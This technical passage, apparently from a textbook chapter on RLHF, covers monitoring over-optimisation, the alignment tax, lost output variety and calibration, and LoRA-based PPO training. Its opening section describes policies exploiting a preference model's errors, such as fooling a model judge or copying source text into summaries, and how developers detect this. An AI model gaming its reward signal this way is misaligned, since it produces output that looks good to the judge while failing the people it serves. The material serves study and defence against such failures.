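Developers cannot tell from the preference score when quality starts to fall, so they need a second measure. The most reliable is to have people compare saved versions of the policy with a fixed baseline. With 400 comparisons per version, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large fall but too large to locate the exact peak. If Gao's curve applies, developers don't need the exact peak. Versions saved at 5, 20 and 80 nats of drift would include one within a factor of two of any peak between 2.5 and 160 nats, and that version would have at least 92% of the available gain.

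A check that takes fewer resources is to split the human comparisons in half and train a preference model on each half. PPO maximises the first model's score, and the second model only scores the results. Both scores should rise at first. When the first keeps rising and the second flattens or falls, the policy has started to exploit errors specific to the first model. This check tends to detect the problem late because the two models share many errors, having started from the same pretrained network and learned from the same pool of labelers.

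The size of the gradient during training can also be a warning sign. In the mathematics runs with a model as judge, Ackermann and colleagues saw it increase when the policy began to fool the judge. On Reddit summaries, it rose and fell with the preference model's error on the policy's current text. Logging it takes very little extra computation, but the researchers warn that it could mislead if the policy moves into a broad region of overrated text. It also spikes for harmless reasons, such as at the start of each round after a reset.

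*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) found another signal in the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. Over-optimised responses had hidden states that were similar to one another and different from those of normal responses. The comparison used groups of eight responses of each kind, already sorted by the researchers, so we don't yet know how early the signal would appear in a live run. In the same paper, a preference model had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Anyone reading twenty samples from a policy trained against it would probably have noticed the apologies.

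Of these checks, only reading samples can catch a fault in the labels. Ziegler's copied summaries would have passed both a comparison by the same labelers and a check with a second preference model trained on their choices. The researchers recognised the problem by reading the summaries themselves and measuring how much of the text came from the source.

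## Loss of other abilities and of variety in the output

Even if the preference scores were perfectly accurate, fine-tuning could cause two other problems. The policy can get worse at tasks that the training prompts don't cover, which researchers call the alignment tax, and it can write a narrower range of responses than the initial model did. The scores don't measure either problem, because the preference model scores one response to one training prompt at a time.

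### What InstructGPT lost

Ouyang and colleagues tested their models on public benchmarks that differed from most of the customer prompts used in training. The table gives scores out of 100 for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included worked examples. The last column shows the published InstructGPT, whose training mixed ordinary text prediction into the PPO updates.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
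|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| QuAC (a series of such questions) | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| DROP (passages that require arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 79.8 | 77.9 | 65.4 | 78.8 |
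| RTE (whether one statement follows from another) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

Plain PPO lowered the model's score by 18 points on SQuADv2 and 13 on translation, but raised its RTE score by 10. The losses in the SFT column are smaller, but that column is for a separate baseline that was trained for longer, not the model PPO started from, so the gap between the two columns only roughly measures PPO's effect.

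Part of the decline may be a change of style. The three passage benchmarks score an answer by its word overlap with a short reference. If the reference is "25 to 44", a correct nine-word sentence that contains it scores only 50. People often prefer full sentences, so a policy can lose points without getting worse at reading. But the scores fell even with worked examples, which show the model what format to use. Without examples, the SQuADv2 score fell from 64.3 to 43.7.

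Ouyang and colleagues worried about the tax because it gives people a reason to use a more capable model that nobody has aligned.

### Adding pretraining text to the updates

Their remedy adds a third term to the objective:

J(π) = average preference score − β × KL(π, ρ) + γ × average of ln π(x) over pretraining text

Here x is a passage from the data GPT-3 was originally trained on, so the new term is the ordinary objective of predicting human-written text. For each small group of responses, the code computes the PPO gradient and then the gradient on pretraining passages, multiplies the second by γ, and adds the two. OpenAI set γ to 27.8 and used eight pretraining passages for every response, or about two million passages for 256,000 responses.

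OpenAI chose γ with the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Values of 20 or more reversed the losses on SQuADv2 and DROP. Larger values also lowered the preference score, but labelers' ratings hardly changed. The same γ worked for all three model sizes. At 175 billion parameters, it recovered all of the lost SQuADv2 score and most of the lost translation score. Recovery was poorer without worked examples, where GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, plain PPO 13.1 and the mixed version 15.2. Longer training also removed some of the protection. When OpenAI doubled the number of responses for the smallest model, its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 fell from above GPT-3's to slightly below.

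The pretraining text also reversed some of PPO's gains in truthfulness, presumably because imitating internet text brings back some of its misconceptions. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, the 175-billion-parameter model gave truthful and informative answers 75% of the time after plain PPO and 69% with the added text, compared with 25% for GPT-3. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the added text lowered the share from 52% to 29%.

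A stronger drift penalty would be simpler, since it needs no pretraining data. Ouyang and colleagues tried this on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with γ at zero and drift measured from the pretrained GPT. They raised β to as much as 2.0, a hundred times its usual value. The preference score fell sharply, and scores on SQuADv2 and DROP still didn't fully recover.

The two terms protect different things. The drift penalty compares the models only on responses to the training prompts, so it does not directly measure how the policy translates French. It also uses the reverse KL, which increases little when the policy stops writing something the initial model wrote often. The other term raises the average of ln π(x) over human text, which is equivalent to lowering the forward KL from the distribution of that text to the policy. That divergence becomes large when the policy gives a very low probability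 to ordinary text on any subject the pretraining data covers.

Later training recipes, including the final one from Zheng and colleagues, have kept the extra term. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) computes it on the SFT examples instead of pretraining text. Developers can do this without the original pretraining data, but it should mainly protect the behaviour shown in those examples.

Alibaba's *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) describes PPO training in which the drift penalty, with β at 0.04 and the team's own preference model, prevented losses on benchmarks of common sense and reading comprehension, but not on those strictly about code or mathematics. The team also added pretraining gradients and found that these needed far more data than PPO itself. A large coefficient on the gradients held back the preference score, and a small one hardly reduced the losses. The report doesn't give benchmark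 scores with and without this extra term. The Qwen team limit their claim about the penalty to the preference model they used. Because InstructGPT lost most on reading comprehension, the Qwen result needs testing before it is applied to other preference models.

### Do larger models pay less?

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) found almost no loss of ability in Anthropic's larger models, based on average accuracy over seven benchmarks, including HellaSwag, MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and TriviaQA. Small models got worse at many tasks after RLHF. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained no worked examples, and did as well as before when it did. The larger models improved on every benchmark except TriviaQA. RLHF on ordinary conversation also made models already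 trained on code better at programming. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) points out that Anthropic got these results without pretraining gradients.

Bai and colleagues warn that studying only small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT lost 18 points on SQuADv2. Anthropic's seven benchmarks include no translation and no questions that require an answer drawn from a long passage, which are the tasks on which InstructGPT lost most. Anthropic also skipped the supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations that InstructGPT received. The results do conflict on HellaSwag, which appears in both sets of tests. Plain PPO lowered InstructGPT's score by about three points, while Anthropic's larger models improved.

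### Averaging the weights

Developers can also reduce the tax after training has finished. If θ₀ stands for the parameters before RLHF and θ for those after it, weight averaging builds a new model with the parameters:

(1 − α) θ₀ + α θ

At α = 0 this is the old model and at α = 1 the new one. Each value of α needs an evaluation but no further training.

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared this with other remedies on OpenLLaMA-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model that they had first fine-tuned on instructions. In their main experiments, they repeatedly sampled several responses to each prompt and fine-tuned the model on the one with the highest preference score, instead of using PPO. As the preference score rose, translation and reading comprehension steadily declined, while common-sense accuracy improved at first and then fell.

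The other remedies included stopping early, penalising changes to the parameters, penalising changes to the outputs, and LoRA, which trains only small added matrices. All of them reduced the loss of old abilities but also lowered the preference score. At a given preference score, averaging kept more of the old abilities than nearly all the other methods. Lin and colleagues reached similar conclusions when they compared averaging with the KL penalty in PPO.

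They also compared averaging with replaying pretraining text, the idea behind InstructGPT's extra term. Even with four times as much replayed text as RLHF data, replay did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks. This may be because the replayed text covered only about 0.01% of the pretraining data.

The effect of averaging varied by layer. When Lin and colleagues averaged only the first 8 of the 26 layers and left the others fully tuned, both the preference score and the benchmark scores improved. They suggest that early layers represent basic features of words that every task uses, so each model's early layers can make up for weaknesses in the other's. A refined method therefore gives each third of the network its own α, chosen to maximise the preference score while keeping the average of the three values fixed. Using six or nine parts instead of three made the trade-off slightly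 worse, probably because the additional α values overfitted the preference score.

They recommend an average α of 0.2, which by their formula gives the tuned model a fifth of the weight. They tested this on two public 7-billion-parameter chat models from the Zephyr series. The first had been trained with DPO by its developers. The test measured how often GPT-4 judged each model's responses better than a reference.

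| Model | Win rate | Reading | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.1 | 37.5 | 66.3 | 36.6 |
| The same, averaged | 9.3 | 38.9 | 66.6 | 37.2 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3 | 41.2 | 66.3 | 38.1 |
| The same, averaged | 11.5 | 42.5 | 66.4 | 38.7 |

These gains are small, but the win rate did not fall. A developer who has finished a PPO run can try α at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in an afternoon, and should choose among them using a judge other than the preference model used in training.

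### Does drift predict forgetting?

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that the KL divergence predicts how much a model forgets, which would let developers watch one number instead of many benchmarks. They trained dozens of copies of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct with different settings on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, some with SFT and others with the reinforcement learning method GRPO, and tested them on six unrelated benchmarks. At the same performance on the new task, the GRPO models kept nearly all their old abilities, while the SFT models lost a substantial part of theirs.

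To find out why, the researchers used a much smaller problem that they could train to completion. They trained a small network to classify pictures of clothing and handwritten digits, then trained it further only on saying whether a digit was even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct label for a picture of an even digit, so many different policies were perfectly accurate. They then checked which measurements predicted how much the network forgot about clothing. The figures are R², the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted curve explains.

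| Measured change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL from the initial model, on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL, on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance between outputs | 0.80 |
| Change in the network's activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Change in the weights | 0.34 to 0.58 |

The training method made no difference to forgetting after accounting for the forward KL. SFT caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when it used the correct labels closest to the initial model's own outputs. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have an advantage because it trains on the model's own samples, which keeps the model close to its initial state. A separate comparison on the science questions supports this, because a version trained only on its own correct answers did about as well as GRPO, which also learns from wrong ones.

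For the language models, the relation between drift and forgetting had an R² of 0.71. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook, quotes the R² of 0.96 without mentioning that it comes from the digit problem. *Retaining by Doing* (2025), by another group at about the same time, reported a weaker relation. GRPO again produced less drift and less forgetting than SFT, but the correlation between the two across models, methods and datasets was 0.52, so a straight line would explain about 27% of the variation. Some models with a larger divergence forgot less, though each estimate of the divergence came from only 100 examples, and that noise would weaken any correlation.

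In InstructGPT, plain PPO lost far more on SQuADv2 than SFT did. This apparent counterexample isn't directly comparable with the results of Shenfeld and colleagues, who compared models with equal performance on the new task. Labelers rated InstructGPT's PPO models well above the SFT baseline, and that improvement may have required more drift. Shenfeld's group also used a different kind of reward, giving 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no KL penalty, so the reward can't rise any further once every answer is correct. A preference score has no such ceiling, and PPO can keep moving the policy for as long as the run lasts.

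Drift is therefore a useful warning but a poor substitute for benchmarks. The direction of KL divergence that best predicted forgetting also takes little compute to measure. Developers can save a few thousand responses from the initial model before training, then average ln(ρ/π) over them for each saved version of the policy.

### How much narrowing the objective asks for

According to *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Kirk and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* that models trained with RLHF produce less varied output than supervised fine-tuned ones. The formula for the optimal policy multiplies each initial probability by exp(r/β), which helps show how much of such a loss is intended.

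The earlier example had three possible responses, ordinary, better and excellent, with scores of 0, 1 and 3. One measure of variety is the effective number of responses, defined as the exponential of the entropy. It equals 3 if all three responses are equally likely and 1 if the policy always writes the same one. The table also includes best-of-n sampling from the initial model.

| Policy | Share of excellent responses | Average score | Effective number |
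|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 0.01 | 0.12 | 1.4 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.15 | 0.63 | 2.4 |
| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 0.72 | 2.28 | 2.2 |
| Optimum, β = 0.25 | 0.996 | 2.99 | 1.03 |
| Best of 16 | 0.15 | 1.11 | 2.4 |
| Best of 128 | 0.72 | 2.45 | 1.8 |

Lowering β first increases variety here, because the initial model nearly always writes the ordinary response and training moves probability to the others. Variety collapses only when β is small compared with the differences in score. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) cites a paper by GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) titled *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*. The arithmetic supports the title's claim only when the penalty is weak.

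Some of this narrowing is welcome, as when the policy stops writing wrong answers to an arithmetic question. But it is a loss when someone asks for ten story ideas, and the preference model can't detect that loss because each idea may score well on its own.

### Narrowing that the optimiser adds

PPO can also make the policy narrower than the optimum. Suppose answers A and B both score 1, and everything else scores 0. The initial model writes A 30% of the time and B 10%. At the optimum, A remains three times as common as B, whatever the value of β.

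A plain policy-gradient step changes each response's logit (its raw output before the softmax) in proportion to its probability times its advantage. Suppose the policy gives answer A with probability 0.30 and answer B with probability 0.10, both score 1, and the average score is 0.4. Both answers then have an advantage of 0.6, but the step raises A's logit by 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.18 and B's by only 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.06, because the policy samples A more often and so reinforces it more. With a step size of 1, the ratio of their probabilities grows from 3 to about 3.4, although the answers are equally good. The drift penalty then gives A a lower combined reward than B, which eventually restores the ratio, but a run that stops early keeps some of the imbalance. Chance adds to the imbalance, since a rare answer may not appear in a batch.

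Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training with a reward of 0 or 1 ends at the perfectly accurate policy closest to the initial model, which would preserve the initial model's ratio of 3 to 1. But their proof treats training as repeatedly reweighting the policy's samples and refitting the policy to them, which ordinary gradient steps only approximate.

A developer can check for this extra narrowing because every response to a prompt has the same combined reward R at the optimum. The developer samples responses from the initial model, scores them with the preference model, and computes R for each under the trained policy. If some kinds of response have a much higher R than the others, the policy produces them less often than it would at the optimum. The responses have to come from the initial model because the trained policy may no longer produce those kinds.

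Comparing PPO with best-of-n is a rougher test that needs no formula. Best-of-n involves no training, so any variety it loses comes from selecting by score. If PPO's output is much less varied than best-of-n output with the same average score, the optimiser is a likely cause. A small difference is only weak evidence of this, because the two methods have slightly different targets, as the table shows.

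If the objective is responsible, a larger β should help, but it lowers the preference score. If the optimiser is responsible, it is better to try larger batches, smaller steps or more samples per prompt first. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites work that changed the form of the penalty, replacing the KL divergence with other divergences in PPO and DPO, which increased variety but reduced alignment.

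### Calibration

A model is calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives a 70% probability are correct 70% of the time. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) notes that pretrained models are often well calibrated and that RLHF models may lose this calibration, with their probabilities skewed towards the more likely answers.

The optimal-policy formula predicts such a skew even when the preference model makes no systematic errors. Suppose a calibrated initial model gives one of two answers a probability of 70%, and the preference model, which came from the same pretrained network, has no further information about which is correct. The preference model then also gives odds of 7 to 3 that the first answer is better, which corresponds to a score difference of ln(7/3), or about 0.85. Multiplying the original odds by exp(0.85/β) raises them to the power 1 + 1/β. The policy therefore gives the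 first answer a probability of 84% at β = 1 and 93% at β = 0.5, although that answer is still correct only 70% of the time.

The distortion in this example is the same as lowering the sampling temperature, so raising the temperature to 1 + 1/β would undo it exactly. A real preference model has some information of its own, and its scores also reflect tone and length, so one temperature will not correct everything. Developers can fit the temperature on held-out questions with known answers and measure the remaining error.

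InstructGPT's bias tests also measured how certain the models were. Each test offers two versions of a sentence, differing for instance in the gender of a pronoun, and records the entropy of the model's choice, where one bit means no preference. On the pronoun test, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 averaged 0.74 bits, the SFT baseline 0.50, plain PPO 0.62, and PPO with pretraining text 0.74. On a second test, the same four models averaged 0.41, 0.24, 0.33 and 0.41. These questions have no correct answer, so they measure certainty, not calibration. The results suggest that pretraining text can reverse the loss of uncertainty, and that supervised fine-tuning can make a model more certain than PPO does, so the loss in a finished model should not all be attributed to PPO.

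### Tests to run before and after training

Developers should run each test on the pretrained model, the initial model and the trained policy, since otherwise they can't separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of PPO. Testing a few versions saved during the run also helps, because some abilities improve before they decline.

| What may be lost | Test | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
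| Abilities outside the training prompts | Benchmarks in knowledge, code, mathematics, translation and reading, with and without worked examples | A fall that remains when the scoring ignores answer format |
| General command of text | Average log-probability of held-out human text on many subjects | A clear drop from the initial model |
| Responses the initial model used to write | Forward KL on saved responses to the training prompts | A faster rise than in the logged reverse KL |
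| Variety for one prompt | Sixteen responses to each of several hundred open-ended prompts, compared by shared phrases and by meaning | Less variety than best-of-n at the same average score |
| Variety across prompts | One response to each of many unrelated prompts | The same openings, structure or opinions throughout |
| Calibration | Questions with known answers, grouped by the probability the model gives its choice | Accuracy well below that probability, even after adjusting the temperature |

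The choice of benchmarks can hide a loss of ability. The six that Shenfeld and colleagues used cover common sense, knowledge, instruction-following and code, but not translation or questions about a passage. Small losses are also harder to detect on a small benchmark. An accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points on WSC, which has 104 questions, but only 0.4 on HellaSwag, which has 10,042.

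Variety needs separate tests at the sampling temperature users will get. OpenAI generated all its benchmark answers at a temperature of zero, where a model always outputs its most probable token, so a policy that had lost every alternative answer would score the same as one that had kept them.

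## Training all of the parameters or only some

Developers can use PPO to train every parameter of the policy and the value model, or they can freeze most of them and train the rest. They usually freeze parameters to save memory. Some researchers also suspect that a policy with few trainable parameters cannot drift far from the initial model, which would make the drift penalty less important.

### Where the memory goes

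For each parameter it trains, a typical program stores a 16-bit weight (2 bytes), a gradient (2 bytes), a more precise 32-bit copy of the weight (4 bytes), and two running averages that the Adam optimiser uses to set the size of each step (8 bytes). That makes 16 bytes. A frozen parameter needs only the 16-bit weight. With four networks of 7 billion parameters each, the totals are:

| Network | Bytes per parameter | Memory, GB |
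|---|---|---|
| Policy | 16 | 112 |
| Value model | 16 | 112 |
| Initial model | 2 | 14 |
| Preference model | 2 | 14 |
| Total | | 252 |

These figures leave out activations, the intermediate results that the program keeps to compute gradients. Nvidia's A100, the processor used in several of the experiments below, has at most 80 GB of memory, so the four networks alone would fill more than three A100s.

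Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient RLHF*, estimated that full PPO training of Llama 7B would take 220 GB on each of eight A100s, including 112 GB for the networks and 101 GB for activations. They scaled this estimate up from measurements on a smaller model because full training didn't fit on their machine. Their software divides the optimiser's data among the processors. If each processor holds all the weights and gradients but only an eighth of the other 12 bytes per trained parameter, the arithmetic above gives 105 GB for the networks, close to their 112 GB.

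### Freezing the lower layers

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and training only the top ones saves memory. DeepMind froze the lower layers in 2022 when training GopherCite, which supports its answers with quotations, and Sparrow, a dialogue agent.

Suppose developers freeze the lower layers of a 7-billion-parameter model, which hold three-quarters of its parameters. The trained quarter takes 28 GB of memory and the frozen part 10.5 GB, so the policy needs 38.5 GB instead of 112 GB. If all four networks started from the same model, and the preference model's own training also left those layers frozen, the lower layers are identical in all four and the program can store them once. The shared layers then take 10.5 GB, the trained upper layers of the policy and the value model take 56 GB, and the frozen upper layers of the other two networks take 7 GB. The total is 73.5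 GB instead of 252 GB.

Sharing the frozen lower layers also saves computation, because the program can run each response through them once and pass the result to all four sets of upper layers. It computes no gradients for the frozen layers, so it doesn't have to keep their activations.

The disadvantage of freezing the lower layers is that training can't change what they do. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after full training in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, and found that nearly every layer had changed to a similar extent. A policy with frozen lower layers therefore has to learn its new behaviour through different weight changes. It may still perform as well, but developers would need to test that on their own task.

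### Low-rank adaptation

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes all the original weights and adds small trained matrices, called an adapter, next to them. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, LoRA replaces it with:

W′ = W + (α/r) × B × A

The rank r is a small number that the developer chooses, and α is a fixed scaling factor. A has r rows and as many columns as W, and B has r columns and as many rows as W. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix and a rank of 16, A and B contain 65,536 numbers each, so LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 1/128 as many.

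The product BA has the same dimensions as W, so the adapter can change every entry of W′. But each column of BA is a linear combination of the 16 columns of B, so the adapter can change the matrix's output in only 16 independent directions. Training usually starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the policy begins as an exact copy of the initial model.

Llama 7B has 32 layers, each with four matrices of 4096 × 4096 and three of 4096 × 11,008. Rank-16 adapters on all of these matrices have about 40 million parameters, which take 0.64 GB at 16 bytes per parameter. The frozen weights still take 14 GB. Four separate networks, two of them with adapters, would take about 57 GB instead of 252 GB.

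LoRA saves less computation than memory. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), full training of an N × N matrix takes about 3N² multiply-and-add operations per token: N² each for the forward pass, passing the gradient to the layer below, and computing the gradient of the weights. LoRA doesn't compute the gradient of the frozen weights, but adds about 6Nr operations for A and B. With N = 4096 and r = 16, LoRA takes 67% as many operations as full training. The saving applies only to the update, since generating responses takes as much computation as before.

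### Switching the adapter off

With LoRA, the policy still contains the initial model, because W never changes. The program gets the initial model's probabilities for a response by running the policy's network again without the BA term. Computing the drift penalty this way takes an extra pass over the text but avoids storing a separate copy of the model.

Santacroce and colleagues use the same method for the other two networks. Their value model starts as a copy of the preference model and learns through its own adapter, so switching off that adapter restores the preference model. Only two full-size networks stay in memory, taking up about 29 GB in the 7B example. In their tests, this used about 20% less total memory than keeping four copies and performed equally well.

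The method depends on which weights lie under the adapter. If the developers also used LoRA for supervised fine-tuning, they must either merge that earlier adapter into W or leave it on when they switch the PPO adapter off. Otherwise the program measures drift from the pretrained model instead of the SFT model. Merging the PPO adapter into W partway through a run has the same effect as replacing the reference model, because drift is then measured from the merged weights. The check for zero log-ratios at step 0 catches the first mistake but not the second, which happens after that step.

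### One backbone for all four networks

Santacroce and colleagues reduce the four networks to one with Hydra. Before PPO, they train a single network with two output layers. One learns to predict the next token of the preferred response in each comparison, and the other learns to score responses from the same comparisons. The scoring loss is multiplied by 0.1. During PPO, they freeze this network and train one adapter for the policy and another for the value model. With both adapters off, the first output layer provides the initial model and the second provides the preference model.

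Hydra avoids the problem that stopped Ziegler and colleagues from sharing a network between the policy and the preference model, because PPO never changes the shared weights. But its supervised stage requires comparisons between responses, so ordinary example responses are not enough.

The table gives measurements for Llama 7B on questions from Stack Exchange, with sequences of 800 tokens. Memory and batch sizes are per processor.

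| Method | Full-size networks | Batch size | Memory for networks, GB | Total memory, GB | Seconds per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training (estimate) | 4 | 1 | 112 | 220 | Not run |
| LoRA | 4 | 1 | 53 | 68 | 18.8 |
| Hydra, two adapters | 1 | 4 | 16 | 71 | 6.5 |
| Hydra, one adapter for both roles | 1 | 4 | 14 | 68 | 5.0 |

Hydra uses about as much total memory as ordinary LoRA because the researchers used the memory it saved to run larger batches, which cut the time per response by 65%. With ordinary LoRA, generating and scoring a response took 17.2 of the 18.8 seconds and the update only 1.5, so a faster update alone would hardly have shortened training.

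GPT-4 then compared the models' responses on four datasets. The figures are each method's average win rate against the others. The results for the smaller model, OPT 1.3B, cover only two of the datasets.

| Method | Llama 7B | OPT 1.3B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 48.6 | 49.1 |
| PPO with LoRA, separate networks | 50.7 | 56.6 |
| Hydra before PPO | 48.5 | 43.5 |
| Hydra after PPO, two adapters | 55.5 | 52.3 |
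| Hydra after PPO, one adapter | 46.5 | 47.5 |

Hydra did better than separate networks at 7 billion parameters and worse at 1.3 billion. The researchers suggest that the smaller network lacked the capacity to learn language modelling and scoring together. Using a single adapter for the policy and the value model made training unstable and gave worse results at both sizes. Stiennon and colleagues had also found that the policy and the value model work better with separate parameters, which separate adapters provide with little extra memory.

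These results are for PPO against a preference model, but they include no comparison with full training. For each policy, the researchers also kept the saved version with the highest recent reward, which favours versions that have exploited the preference model.

### Comparing LoRA with full training

Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, also trained Llama 7B with PPO against a preference model. Their models and data, including a preference model trained on human judgements of 10,000 instructions, came from AlpacaFarm, an open platform for RLHF experiments. Their LoRA adapters had rank 8 and covered only the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. Full training in AlpacaFarm needed eight A100s, while LoRA needed two and finished in about ten hours.

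A group of language models compared each policy's responses with those of text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, on 805 instructions. The SFT model won 37.0% of the time, AlpacaFarm's PPO policy with all parameters trained won 46.7%, and the LoRA policy won 47.5% on average over three runs.

This comparison isn't controlled, because Sun and colleagues lacked the resources to run full training themselves. They compared their LoRA policy, trained for 100 steps, with AlpacaFarm's published policy, trained for the equivalent of 40. AlpacaFarm's developers chose their policy by its simulated win rate, so its shorter run was not necessarily a handicap. The result still shows that LoRA can achieve most or all of the improvement that full PPO training achieved on this benchmark.

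They also asked each model to write biographies of 183 people and measured the share of factual claims that were correct.

| Model | Correct claims | Claims per response | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 39.7% | 19.3 | 121 |
| PPO, all parameters | 34.5% | 37.1 | 248 |
| PPO with LoRA | 39.4% | 26.7 | 171 |
| PPO with LoRA, no drift penalty | 38.4% | 33.9 | 218 |

Training all of the parameters reduced accuracy by about five points, while LoRA hardly changed it. Length could explain part of this, since a longer biography has to include more obscure facts. But the LoRA policy trained without a penalty made nearly as many claims as the fully trained policy and was still four points more accurate. The fully trained policy is a single published model, so the difference could also come from its other training settings.

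In *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024) ran the matched comparison that Sun and colleagues could not. For each task, they trained one policy in full and others with LoRA, all against the same reward model. They used REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient algorithm, instead of PPO, but kept a value model and a KL penalty. The table gives results for Google's PaLM 2 S, as judged by another language model. The LoRA figures are the best of the four ranks they tried.

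| Task | SFT | Full training | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless responses | 75.5 | 96.6 | 98.2 |
| Helpful responses | 50 | 63.0 | 61.3 |
| Reddit summaries | 50 | 87.0 | 86.5 |
| Message summaries | 50 | 73.2 | 75.5 |
| Operating a phone's interface | 77.7 | 81.6 | 86.4 |

Neither LoRA nor full training is consistently better. LoRA used 74% to 80% of the peak memory of full training and ran 5% to 30% faster. The savings were modest because the frozen networks still take up memory and the measured time includes generating and scoring the responses. LoRA saved more memory when training the reward models, where its peak was 43% to 74% of that of full training.

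LoRA did less well on the smallest model, PaLM 2 XXS. Sidahmed and colleagues describe it as marginally short of full training, but its win rate on Reddit summaries was 31.7%, compared with 48.4% for full training. The same row of their results also lists 31.7% for LoRA on message summaries, so one of the two figures could be a copying error. If both are right, developers of small models have a good reason to test full training, which also needs the fewest resources at that size.

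### How much a reward can teach

An adapter's capacity matters only if training provides more information than the adapter can store. Thinking Machines argue that policy gradients provide very little. The gradient for a response is a direction, ∇ln π, multiplied by the advantage. The direction depends on the policy and the text, so all the information about the reward comes from the advantage. If the reward is binary, the advantage provides at most about one bit per response.

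In one reinforcement learning run, the model trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 responses to each. At one bit per response, the run provides at most about 320,000 bits of information, while a rank-1 adapter on every layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters. Supervised training provides information with every token, so it can use up a small adapter's capacity much sooner.

Their experiments support the argument. On two sets of mathematics problems, rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as full training, within the noise, after the researchers tuned the learning rate for each. Larger runs with Qwen3-8B gave almost identical curves for adapters of different ranks and for full training. All these runs used a reward for correct answers and a basic policy-gradient algorithm without a value model.

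For PPO against a preference model, the count is less clear. A preference score can take more than two values. If it has 16 distinguishable levels, each response provides at most 4 bits, and the two million responses in Ziegler's runs provide at most 8 million. Thinking Machines cite an estimate that networks can store 2 bits per parameter, so a rank-16 adapter with 40 million parameters can store 80 million bits. But the value model usually starts as a copy of the preference model, so its predictions can give each token a separate signal about what the preference model scores highly. At 4 bits for each of 24 tokens, the upper limit rises to 192 million bits. Most of those signals surely overlap, but we can no longer be certain from this count that the adapter is large enough.

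Having enough capacity also doesn't guarantee that training will find a good solution. In the phone-interface task of Sidahmed and colleagues, the rank-1 policy scored 77.7%, the same as the SFT model, while the rank-16 policy scored 86.4%. Adapter placement may be part of the reason. Sidahmed and colleagues, like Sun and colleagues, put adapters only on the attention layers. Thinking Machines found that this works less well than putting them on the feed-forward layers, which hold most of a model's parameters. In a supervised test, attention adapters with 250 million parameters did worse than feed-forward adapters with 240 million, so the number of parameters doesn't explain the difference. Thinking Machines saw the same pattern in reinforcement learning on mathematics.

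*TinyLoRA*, from Meta's AI research group, takes the idea further. According to a published summary, a Qwen2.5 model reached 91% accuracy on school mathematics problems after reinforcement learning on only 13 parameters. Such results are hard to interpret because, as Thinking Machines point out, Qwen's pretraining data included material that improves mathematical performance. Training may mostly have brought out abilities the model already had.

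### How few weights full training changes

Updating all of a model's weights might seem wasteful if full training leaves most of them unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and related methods such as DPO left between 68.5% and 96% of weights unchanged. In one of the published models, trained with PPO for mathematics, the figure was 80.8%. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

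Mukherjee and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen-2.5-7B with GRPO. With the drift penalty, 69.8% of weights stayed the same, and without it 68.8% did, so the penalty was not the reason most weights stayed unchanged. They attribute the effect to training on text to which the policy already assigns high probability, which requires only small changes. Supervised training on responses selected from the model's own output also left most weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar text changed more than 90% of them.

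They then repeated two training runs, one with DPO and one with PRIME, a reinforcement-learning method for reasoning, and updated only the weights that had changed the first time. The new models matched or slightly outperformed the originals on every test. This is of little direct help to someone with limited computer memory, because finding those weights requires training all of them first. Which weights change also depends partly on the random seed. With a different seed, about 60% of the changed weights were the same, compared with 37% expected by chance.

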